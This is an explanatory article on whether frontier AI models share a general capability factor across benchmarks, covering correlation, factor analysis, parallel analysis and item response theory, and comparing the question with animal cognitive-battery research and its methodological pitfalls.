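# Do different frontier AI models share a common factor of capabilities and failures?

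## How a common factor is found in a table of test scores

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that a developer trains on a great deal of text and then tunes to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Developers and outside evaluators compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark may cover graduate-level science, another programming, and another questions about long documents. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and a single number per model accounts for much of the difference between models' scores.

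In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the rest, and he explained this by proposing a single underlying variable, *g*, for general intelligence. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of his work to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker. By a general factor, they mean a single statistical dimension that correlates positively with every test in a set and accounts for much of the difference between test-takers. People disagree about what such a factor means in AI models, and about whether the models share failures as well as strengths. Much of this disagreement is about what the statistics can show.

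### From scores to correlations

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. The example below has four invented models and three invented tests, with scores in percent.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 70 |

Model D beats model A everywhere. B and C are harder to rank, since C is far ahead in coding and behind in science.

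A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. The calculation converts each score into the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) it lies above or below its column's mean. It then multiplies each model's two converted scores and averages the products over all models. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when the columns have no linear relation. In the invented table, maths correlates at 0.82 with coding and at 0.71 with science, while coding and science correlate at only 0.18.

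All three correlations are above zero, so the table has a positive manifold, meaning that every pair of tests correlates positively across test-takers. The term describes only the sign of the correlations, which can still be too weak to be useful, so their average matters too.

Real tables are larger and are missing many scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. It covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each being one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark. Across those 96, all 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published results for 39 models and 14 benchmarks and could fill 42% of the table, partly because newer benchmarks did not exist when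 the older models came out. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. Their 28 correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82, though Krakauer accepted pairs with as few as five models in common. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

Zhu's average and Epoch AI's median are rank correlations, which use each model's rank instead of its score. Ranks suit benchmarks because scores bunch up as models approach full marks, and a straight line then poorly fits the relation between two benchmarks' scores.

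### Components and factors

Principal component analysis replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. The analyst first standardises the tests, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation), and then finds the weights that make one weighted sum vary most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the variance could be increased without limit by scaling up the weights. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The next component is the sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. The total variance of *k* standardised tests is *k*, so the first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by *k*.

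If all *k* tests correlate with one another at the same positive value *r*, the share has a simple formula:

share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Because every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, the best weights are equal. The sum of the standardised scores on *k* tests has variance *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each test contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different tests contributes *r*. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√*k*. This divides the variance by *k* and gives an eigenvalue of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. For five tests that correlate at 0.73, the eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.73 = 3.92, so the factor's share of the total variance is 3.92 / 5, or 78%.

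The statement that one component "explains 78% of the variance" in these five tests just restates their correlation of 0.73, so it is not further evidence. The share also depends on the number of tests. At the same correlation, it would be 86.5% for two tests and 73% for a hundred. Five uncorrelated tests would still give 20%, so a large share from a short list of benchmarks deserves some suspicion.

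Real correlations are never all equal, so using their average for *r* in the formula gives a minimum for the true share. Krakauer's figures for four benchmarks can be used to check this. In three successive groups of models, the average correlations were 0.72, 0.90 and 0.73, which imply shares of 79%, 92.5% and 80%, and Krakauer reports 79%, 92% and 80%. In the newest group, the average was 0.43, which implies 57%, but the reported share was 64%, so the correlations in that group must have varied more.

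Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where correlations come from. Each score has a part that the test has in common with other tests and a part of its own:

*z* = λ*g* + *e*

Here *z* is a model's standardised score on a test, *g* is the model's standing on the common factor, and *e* is the part of the score specific to that test, including noise. The loading λ measures how strongly the test's scores depend on the factor. If one factor is enough to explain the correlations between tests, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. The analyst starts with the observed correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them.

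Factor analysis and component analysis give different results for the five tests that correlate at 0.73. In factor analysis, each loading has to be √0.73, or about 0.85, so the factor accounts for 73% of the variance. The first component accounted for 78%. The extra five points are variance specific to single tests. A component includes some of this variance because it is a sum of actual scores. The gap is (1 − *r*)/*k*, where *r* is the correlation and *k* is the number of tests, so it narrows as the number of tests grows. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) explains that component analysis uses the full table of correlations, with 1s on the diagonal, whereas factor analysis first replaces each 1 with the variance the test shares with the others. Zhu preferred factor analysis because the aim was to isolate what the benchmarks have in common.

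The same kind of equation can express rival theories. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares a model in which one factor underlies every question on every benchmark with a model in which each benchmark has its own factor, uncorrelated with the others. The second model matches what the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. It implies zero correlation between benchmarks, so the average correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 above are enough to reject it. Those averages don't establish a single factor, because two or three correlated factors would also make all the benchmarks correlate positively.

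The word "loading" has two uses in published results. With a single factor and standardised scores, a loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports loadings above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks in a set of 156 models. Krakauer's loadings on a five-benchmark set are lower, at 0.44 to 0.46, because they are the weights of a principal component. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so five equal weights would be 0.45 each. The eigenvalue was 4.50, and multiplying the weights by its square root gives correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

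"Variance explained" is even more ambiguous, so two studies that both report "about 75%" may be reporting different quantities. Zhu's 96 complete rows give at least four figures for the leading dimension. The first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance. When Zhu extracted three factors, their squared loadings summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor explained 74.5% of the common variance (7.79 out of 10.45) but 65% of the total (7.79 out of 12). If only one factor is extracted, it explains 100% of the common variance by construction.

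### How many factors to keep

The equation allows any number of factors, each with its own set of loadings, so the analyst must decide how many to keep. The Kaiser rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the argument that a component should account for at least as much variance as a single test. But in a table of random numbers with 96 rows and 12 columns, some columns will correlate by chance, which is enough to push the first few eigenvalues above 1. Cosemans and colleagues note that the rule regularly keeps too many factors for this reason.

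Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real table's eigenvalues with those that arise by chance. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers (Cosemans and colleagues used 100) with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, and computes the eigenvalues of each. This gives a range of chance values for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on. A common threshold is the 95th percentile of each range. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, the analyst keeps each factor whose real eigenvalue is above its threshold and stops at the first that is not.

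In Zhu's data, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor is kept. Parallel analysis of the 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models on 163 tasks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three passed the test. With that many tasks, groups of similar ones are more likely to appear as separate factors.

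Another reason for caution about a one-factor result is an objection, relayed by Cosemans and colleagues, that random tables are the right comparison only for the largest eigenvalue. Random tables contain no factor, but a second factor has to be detected in data that already contain one. In Zhu's analysis, the twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12 and the largest is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass the threshold of 1.57. The result is therefore strong evidence for a dominant factor but rather weak evidence that there are no others. A revised form of parallel analysis addresses this by comparing the second eigenvalue with simulated data that contain one factor. Other rules give different counts. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, gives four factors for the same data, but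 Zhu discounts that result because the criterion allows factors with very little common variance.

With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. Analysts choose among them by "rotating" the factors towards a pattern that is easy to interpret. The varimax method keeps the factors uncorrelated. If there is a strong general factor, varimax hides it by spreading its variance over several factors. Oblique methods such as oblimin let the factors correlate. The psychologists Preacher and MacCallum warn that one popular routine (principal components, eigenvalues above 1, varimax) can give seriously misleading results. None of these steps is a neutral default for analyzing AI models either.

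### Item response theory

A benchmark total conceals which questions a model got right. Item response theory (IRT) works at the level of the question. It is a family of models that predict success on each question from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty and discrimination. In the one-parameter logistic model the question has only a difficulty, *b*, and a test-taker of ability θ answers correctly with probability

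*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of success climbs with ability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

If a question has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, the exponent for an AI model with ability 1 is −1.5. Since e^−1.5 is 0.223, the model's success rate is 1/1.223, or 82%. The same calculation gives 18% for a model with ability −1. If the discrimination were 0.5, the rates would be 62% and 38%, and an evaluator could infer much less from a right answer about which model gave it. If the discrimination stayed at 1.5 but the difficulty were 1, the rates would be 50% and 5%.

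Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the answers of 102 language models to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination. The procedure finds the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. It can then hold the question parameters fixed and place a new model on the scale from a few dozen answers. Many of the questions with low discrimination turned out to have wrong answer keys, which makes sense because greater ability does not help a model match a wrong key. Krumdick and colleagues drop questions that every model passes or every model fails, because they do not help with the estimate.

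The multidimensional version gives each test-taker several abilities and each question a loading on each of them, so test-takers with the same total score can have different strengths. Suppose one model has ability 1 in maths and −1 in recall, and another has the reverse. On a pure maths question with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0, the first model succeeds 82% of the time and the second 18%. On a matching recall question, the rates swap. A one-dimensional analysis of a test with equal numbers of both questions would assign the two models the same ability and predict a 50% success rate for each on every question.

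Extra dimensions improved predictions in one study but not in another. Krumdick and colleagues used a statistical model with one general ability, which affects every question, plus further abilities. After only 16 answers from a new AI model, it predicted that model's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error under seven percentage points, and it did better than a one-dimensional model in most settings. Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting a separate one-dimensional model to each benchmark worked better than using multidimensional models or a single scale across all benchmarks. They had six benchmarks, while Krumdick and colleagues had 163 tasks, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

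### Four claims that need separate evidence

The question of whether AI models share a common factor involves four separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the next. People often go from saying that models "have a common factor" to saying that they "all fail in the same way", which is a different claim.

The mildest claim about a common factor is that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. Correlations between the columns of total scores establish this pattern, and factor analysis summarises it. The totals don't show which questions each model missed, so two models could each score 80% on every benchmark without failing any of the same questions.

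The claim that models fail the same questions is about individual questions, and it needs a baseline because some overlap is bound to occur. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If all questions are equally hard and the models fail independently, both fail on about 6% of them (0.25 × 0.25). Now suppose half the questions are easy, with a success rate of 95%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 55%. Each model still scores 75% overall, but both now fail on about 10% of questions, even though they share no flaw other than doing worse on the hard ones. Errors are therefore called *correlated* when two models fail on the same questions, or give the same wrong answer, more often than a stated baseline predicts. A one-dimensional IRT model can supply such a baseline because it assumes that, once the models' abilities and the question are known, one model's answer doesn't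 help predict another's.

That *models give the same wrong answer* is a stronger claim. If two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong and pick at random among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. More agreement than that suggests their errors have a common cause, which might be a misconception in the training text or just one option that is more tempting than the others. Tables that record only whether each answer was right or wrong cannot show whether models chose the same wrong option.

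The strongest claim about a common factor is that a single cause produces it. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores. Psychological *g* would be a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. Some researchers who study human intelligence accept the regularity but deny the capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in the 1910s that tests will correlate if each draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes, even with no master process among them. Others hold that separate abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. All these accounts predict a positive manifold, in which every test correlates positively with the others, so finding one doesn't show which account is right. Krakauer suggests that the correlations in AI models' scores may likewise reflect a mechanism the models share,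 such as their architecture and training objective, or may reflect shared training text and the fact that later models are better.

### A factor belongs to a population of models

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, not a part of any one member. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about Spearman's *g*, calling it "a feature of the population sample" rather than a measure of how general any single agent is. A model's score on the factor is its position relative to the other models in the table. A table with only one model has no correlations and so no factor, however able that model is. There would also be no factor if every model answered every question correctly.

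The factor can therefore change with the choice of models, even if the models and tests themselves stay the same. Suppose the five tests that correlate at 0.73 are given only to models from the middle of the range, whose spread on the factor is half as large. The common variance falls to a quarter of its value, from 0.73 to 0.18, while the 0.27 specific to each test stays the same. The correlation becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.27), or 0.40, and the first component's share of the variance drops from 78% to 52%.

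Epoch AI notes that the range of models tested affects how closely results on different tests agree. Results on Time Horizons, a test from the evaluation group METR, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings can differ more on a test such as Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. Krakauer's figures may show the same effect. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects the fall with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm that the structure changed.

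Another difficulty is deciding which models count as separate members of the population. Spearman's successors could test thousands of unrelated people, but AI models in the same family share a developer, a base model or training outputs, so they are not independent cases. Zhu's 96 rows come from 89 distinct models. Krakauer adds that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so even distinct models are not random draws from a population. Standard parallel analysis ignores these relationships because it draws every row of its random tables independently, so it will overstate the evidence from a table of closely related models.

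A high score on the common factor does not show whether a model is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that does not compare an agent with others, provided the difficulty of each task is determined by the task itself. They define an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, so an agent can be weak but general, or strong but narrow.

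There are three current explanations for the capability factor. The first is that models differ mainly in a single general ability, which would account for the dominant "General Capability" dimension described in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The second is that the factor is a by-product of how developers build models, because they train them on overlapping text, improve them steadily with each release and work towards the same well-known benchmarks, all of which raises every score at once. The third is that models have several distinct abilities, which look like one because developers have tended to improve them together.

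## What cognitive test batteries in animals found, and where they went wrong

Psychologists began looking for a general factor in animals in the 1930s, after Spearman's work on *g* became widely known, and they have debated explanations similar to those proposed for humans. The early researchers gave rats, mice and chicks a few tests each, mostly mazes, and reported positive correlations. Interest then lapsed until the late 1990s. The research since then is useful to anyone who tests AI models. Experimenters had few animals to test, many of them related, and could not tell them what a task was for. Some apparent differences in intelligence turned out to come from the testing procedure.

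Much of the argument depends on a distinction in *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) between two kinds of general factor. The paper uses *g* for a factor found among individuals of one species and *G* for one found among the averages of different species. It would be evidence of *g* if mice that learn one task quickly also tended to learn the others quickly, and evidence of *G* if some species outperformed others on nearly every task.

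Biologists look for both because evolution does not easily explain general intelligence. A specialised ability, such as a bird's memory for where it has stored food, solves a recurring problem directly. A general ability seems to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it helps only if the animal learns something useful with it. Humans evidently have one. If other animals do too, researchers can compare species to learn which conditions favour it.

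### How researchers give a battery to animals

A test battery is a set of tasks that researchers give to the same individuals, meant to cover different kinds of thinking. For one battery, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018, *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*) reared 200 pheasant chicks from hatching in identical aviaries. Twice a day for nearly seven weeks, each chick could walk alone into a testing arena and work on tasks for mealworms.

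In one task, a chick chose between two wells covered with crepe paper. The well with a green ring held a worm, and hard card blocked the well with a blue ring. After 50 trials, the researchers swapped the colours and ran another 50 to measure how quickly the chick could drop a habit. In a test of self-control, they put a worm inside a transparent tube and counted how often the chick pecked at the wall before it reached in through an open end. Other tasks involved remembering which of ten wells held food, tearing through paper, and catching a worm that jerked about on the hand of a clock. Of the 200 chicks, 31 took part in all 290 trials of the nine tasks.

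Each task yields one number per bird. For the colour tasks, van Horik and colleagues fitted a curve to the bird's right and wrong choices and recorded the trial at which the predicted chance of success reached 80%. A lower number is better on this measure, so they reversed it. Otherwise a bird that was good at everything would have scored low on some tasks and high on others, and related abilities would have correlated negatively. The resulting table is like the one for AI models, with birds in place of models.

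A search for *G* needs one row of scores per species. Researchers can give several species the same battery and average the scores on each test within each species, or they can collect published results.

### General factors within a species

The best evidence comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave mice a standard battery of five tasks: learning to fear a signal, to avoid something unpleasant, to tell odours apart, and to find their way through a dry maze and a water maze. In several experiments, the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*), close to the 40% typical of human tests.

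The correlations behind these figures are weak, however. If the first component explains 38 to 43% of the variance in five tasks, the average correlation between the tasks is at most 0.23 to 0.29, compared with about 0.8 for the AI benchmarks that Zhu and Krakauer analysed. Most of the studies that Burkart and colleagues list found that the first component explained roughly 30 to 40% of the variance, but Locurto and colleagues found only 19% in 60 mice and concluded that there was no *g*.

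The mouse factor predicts performance outside the battery. Mice with high *g* are better at ignoring distractions, have a larger working memory, and do better on reasoning tasks, such as working out by elimination what a new item means. Training mice's working memory raised their *g*, mainly by improving their attention. In a sample of 241 mice, the factor explained 38% of the variance, but the 78 that took extra spatial tasks also showed a separate spatial factor.

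Animals' scores on different cognitive tests are usually weakly correlated. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) pooled 555 such correlations and found an average of about 0.19. With that average correlation, the first principal component of five tests would still explain at least 35% of the variance, compared with 20% if the tests were uncorrelated.

The evidence from primates is thinner. Banerjee and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) on 11 tasks that measured abilities such as memory, self-control and telling quantities apart. Many scores were missing, so they used a Bayesian model, which can estimate a factor from incomplete data. They found a general factor and no narrower ones, but 22 animals are too few to rule out narrower ones.

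One factor was not enough to explain chimpanzees' scores in the largest study, in which Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks. Some tasks were physical, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, and others were social, such as following a person's gaze. The chimpanzees' scores needed two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of physical and social tasks, while the children's scores needed three. Human test scores normally do show *g*. If the battery could not detect it in children, its failure to detect it in chimpanzees is weak evidence that they lack it.

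Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did report *g*, which passed parallel analysis. They estimated that genes accounted for about 53% of the variation in it. Herrmann's group had assigned tasks to domains in advance, whereas Hopkins's group derived the components from the data, and this difference affects the answer. Even then, a varimax rotation of the same data made the general factor seem to vanish. The tasks' loadings on Hopkins's factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so at least one task was almost unrelated to it.

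All these studies assume that an animal's score reflects something lasting about the animal. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* (Bohn, Eckert and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. The researchers gave five tasks to 43 great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) every two weeks for a year and a half. In one task, the experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook that cup, and the ape had to infer from the rattle where the food was. In a harder version, the experimenter shook the empty cup, and the ape had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other.

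Bohn and colleagues divided each score into a stable trait, a part specific to the day, and measurement error. Once they had removed the error, stable traits accounted for more than 75% of the differences between apes. The stable traits measured by different tasks also correlated, which they took as a sign of shared cognitive processes. Since the sample mixed four species, average differences between species may account for some of that correlation.

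The pigeon study by Flaim and Blaisdell shows how much a result can depend on one measure. They gave 22 pigeons four touchscreen tasks: learning arbitrary pairs of pictures, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and pecking a target as soon as it lit up. The memory task gave two measures, so the analysis had five measures in total. Some of the correlations were negative. The first component explained 36% of the variance and the second 32%, so neither dominated.

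Flaim and Blaisdell then left out the reaction-time task because they could not separate the time a bird took to decide from the time it took to move. The four remaining measures all loaded positively on the first component, whose share of the variance rose to 44 or 45%, and Flaim and Blaisdell described this component as similar to *g*. But its eigenvalue was about 1.8 with or without the reaction-time task, and its share rose only because the total variance fell from 5 to 4. Two of the four measures also came from the same memory task, the picture-pair task loaded at no more than 0.25, and a second component still had an eigenvalue above 1, so the results give little support for a single factor in pigeons.

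### Differences between species

The evidence for *G* looks stronger. Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined published experiments on 24 kinds of primate, using nine procedures such as reaching round an obstacle, using a tool and learning which of two objects hides food. One dimension captured most of the differences, and the great apes ranked above all the other primates. Burkart and colleagues give its strength as 85%, but describe this figure in one place as the share of species rankings that *G* correctly predicted and in another as the share of variance it explained. They also warn against comparing it with the shares from component analysis.

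Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used counts of published reports of behaviour instead of test scores. The reports covered innovation, social learning, tool use, deception, and getting at food that is hard to extract in 62 primate species. One component explained 65% of the variance, and it correlated with brain size and with Deaner's *G*. The agreement between this component and *G* is the best argument for *G*, because counts of field reports and laboratory experiments have different weaknesses.

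In a commentary on the review, Ludwig Huber objected to drawing conclusions from counts of reports. Very few reports describe true imitation in marmosets and tamarins, for example, yet laboratory tests have shown that marmosets can do it. In another commentary, Shuker and colleagues pointed to a bias that could produce *G* even if no common factor existed. Observers of a species that lives in large groups watch more individuals per hour, so they will report more of every behaviour. The primate studies corrected for research effort but not for the number of animals in view. Deaner's experiments avoid this problem, although they came from different laboratories with different procedures.

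### Whether the factor is an ability

Burkart and colleagues concluded that mice and primates probably do have some general cognitive ability. They based this on what the factors predict as well as on the correlations themselves. In mice, *g* goes with attention, working memory and reasoning. Across primates, *G* goes with brain size and with self-control in a separate set of experiments. If species had evolved only specialised abilities, each should have its own profile of strengths, rather than the same species doing well on everything. They conceded that hardly anyone had checked *g* in this way within a primate species.

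Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch replied in a commentary titled *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so a harmful mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to lower all of them, and animals with more such mutations will do worse on every test. Arden and Zietsch therefore predicted that researchers would find *g* in most species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. They cited evidence that people who inherit more identical stretches of DNA from both parents, which expose harmful recessive genes, score lower on cognitive tests.

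Franck Ramus extended Thomson's argument about overlapping processes. Each gene affects several properties of the brain, each of those properties affects several cognitive functions, and each function affects several test scores. Correlations therefore arise at every step, even in a mind made up entirely of specialised parts. Ramus applied the same reasoning to species. As two species separate, the genes that diverge will change several abilities at once.

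These objections show only that positive correlations among tests can't settle whether animals have general intelligence. Ruben Arslan and colleagues concluded that the null hypothesis should be some positive correlation, not zero. They also noted that the review named no species in which a large, well-designed study had looked for *g* and failed to find it. If every species has *g*, its presence can't explain what makes some species intelligent.

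Experiments that intervene are more informative. If a core ability causes the correlations, training it should improve performance on quite different tasks. The results on mice and working memory suggest that it does, though Arslan and colleagues argue that studies of people have not established such transfer. There is even less evidence that *g* matters in an animal's life. In one study of 21 bowerbirds, males with higher scores mated more successfully, but a study of 11 found no such relation.

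### Where the studies went wrong

**Small samples.** The study of 11 bowerbirds used six tasks and reported a general factor that explained 44% of the variance. With six tasks, that share implies an average correlation between tasks of at most 0.33. Chance could have produced much of this pattern, because with 11 birds, two unrelated tests will correlate more strongly than 0.6, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty. With 106 animals, the size of Herrmann's chimpanzee group, the corresponding figure is 0.19. Small samples can also hide a real factor, which is why Burkart and colleagues give little weight to failures to find one and recommend repeating the same battery on new animals.

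**Unreliable tasks.** A task can work well for a group and badly for individuals. In one of the tasks that Bohn and colleagues used, apes chose between plates with five and seven pieces of food. As a group they beat chance in every round of testing, so the task looked sound. But its reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between individuals, was only 0.47, against 0.75 or more for most of the others. Unreliability weakens correlations according to a standard formula:

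observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.75, the observed correlation will be about 0.30. Song sparrows' scores changed a good deal from year to year, and this low reliability may explain why their scores, unlike those of most birds tested, needed two factors. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) note in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* that scores in the tamarin battery also correlated rather weakly between different sessions of the same task.

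**The tasks in a battery may all measure associative learning.** Shaw and colleagues found a factor that explained 34% of the variance in task performance among 16 New Zealand robins. Their six tasks included telling colours apart, telling shapes apart, switching to a newly rewarded cue and remembering a location. In each of these, the bird learns by trial and error which cue leads to food. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea argued that a robin could do well on all such tasks just by forming associations quickly. They recommended training all the animals to the same standard, then giving each a single trial with new material that it can solve only if it has learned a rule.

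The choice of tasks can determine whether a general factor appears. When van Horik and colleagues analysed all nine of their pheasant tasks, no factor passed parallel analysis. They then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 gave a significant factor that explained between 28 and 35% of the variance. At a 5% threshold, one would expect about four by chance, although the number could vary widely because the sets overlap so much. A team that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported a general factor in pheasants. Huber pointed out that designers of human intelligence tests often select tasks deliberately, keeping only those that correlate positively with the rest.

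**Motivation and fear can be mistaken for ability.** In several experiments, female marmosets and tamarins did better than males at solving problems. But the females are also keener on food, and the males spend more time watching for danger. The sex difference in marmosets disappeared when researchers took into account whether the males were paying attention to the task. Boldness can also affect scores. Chimpanzees and orangutans that readily approached new objects and strangers scored higher on physical tasks, perhaps because they were more willing to handle the apparatus. Boldness may also have affected the sample in the pheasant study, since the 31 chicks that completed every trial were probably not the most timid of the 200.

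A trait such as fearfulness can create a general factor because it affects performance on every task. Matzel and colleagues tested this possibility in 43 mice by taking 21 further measurements, including running speed, balance, grip and responses to stress. The mice with high *g* explored more, but they were not less fearful by direct measures. In later experiments, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning. Fear is therefore an unlikely explanation for the general factor in mice. When Burkart and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had run comparable checks on *g* in primates.

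Some tasks suit one species' body or senses better than another's. For years, pigeons seemed unable to grasp "the same". In the usual test, an animal sees a sample shape and then chooses the match from two shapes. Monkeys that had learned this with one set of shapes could do it with new ones, but pigeons mostly could not. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace the failure to two details of the procedure. Many experimenters required few or no pecks at the sample before the choices appeared, and pigeons then tended to memorise the whole display. The other detail was the small number of training shapes, since two shapes produce only four displays to memorise.

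Pigeons did as well as monkeys on new material when experimenters required 20 pecks at the sample and trained the birds with three shapes, which make 12 possible displays. The monkeys had needed neither change. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to adapt the test to them. Tests also have to suit an animal's senses. Most male marmosets cannot tell red from green, so experiments described by Schubiger and colleagues used blue and yellow or black and white objects. If every task in a battery suited monkeys better than pigeons, the pigeons would do worse on all of them, and an analyst would find a *G* that reflected the equipment.

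**Related species were counted as independent.** Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all ranked near the top in Deaner's analysis, but they may all have inherited their large brains and high scores from a shared ancestor. In that case, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and an ordinary correlation across species overstates the evidence. Biologists correct for this with regressions that use the family tree to account for similarities between close relatives. Burkart and colleagues used one and found that *G* was still related to self-control, accounting for about 66% of its variance, but they had only 11 species.

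### Reading *G* as if it were *g*

The last pitfall can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two species take two tests. On both tests, one species averages 30 points above the overall mean and the other 30 points below. Within each species, the standard deviation is 10 points on each test and the two tests correlate at −0.5, so an animal that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. An analyst then pools equal numbers of animals from both species.

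The variance of each test has a part from the gap between the species and a part from the spread within them. The covariance, which is the average product of an animal's distances from the two means, has the same two parts:

variance = 30² + 10² = 1,000

covariance = (30 × 30) + (−0.5 × 10 × 10) = 850

pooled correlation = 850 / 1,000 = +0.85

The pooled data have a strong general factor, whose first component explains 92.5% of the variance, even though the correlation is negative in both species. A smaller gap between the species averages would also make the pooled correlation positive. If the averages lie *d* points either side of the overall mean, the pooled correlation is (*d*² − 50) / (*d*² + 100), which is positive once *d* is a little over 7. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a correlation within groups changes sign after the groups are pooled.

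The evidence for *g* and *G* also differs in animals, though no animal study has shown a reversal as stark as this one. Primates show *G* across dozens of species, while the evidence for *g* within chimpanzees is mixed. Amici and colleagues tested 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found neither *g* nor *G*. Burkart and colleagues attribute such failures to small samples and noisy individual scores, which averages smooth out. They also say that researchers have to validate *g* and *G* separately before treating them as the same thing. Arden and Zietsch suggest that the causes may even be unrelated. For example, harmful mutations that vary among individuals could produce *g* but not *G*.

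Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues argued that the same general factor, *g*, underlies differences within and between species. They found that children's lead over chimpanzees was largest on the tasks that loaded most on *g*. But the correlation became nearly perfect only after they removed all but three tasks, and a near-perfect correlation across three points is weak evidence. They dropped the other tasks because the children's scores varied too little, in some cases perhaps because the tasks were too easy. A task that distinguishes between individual chimpanzees but not between children lacks measurement invariance, because its scores relate to ability differently in the two species.

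Each of these pitfalls has a counterpart in tests of AI models.

| Pitfall in animal studies | Counterpart in tests of AI models |
|---|---|
| Small samples | Few models with scores on every benchmark |
| Unreliable tasks | Scores that change with the wording of the prompt or from one run to the next |
| Several tasks that all tap associative learning | Several benchmarks that share a format or draw on the same skill |
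| Motivation or fear posing as ability | Refusals, wrongly formatted answers or short limits on reasoning that count as failures |
| Tasks that suit one species' body or senses | Prompts, tools or input types that suit one developer's models |
| Related species counted as independent | Models from one family counted as separate cases |
| *G* read as *g* | A factor across models of very different size and date, read as a factor among similar models |

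## The case that one general ability drives benchmark scores

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate far more strongly than animals' scores on different cognitive tests do. The simplest explanation is that models differ mainly in one general ability.

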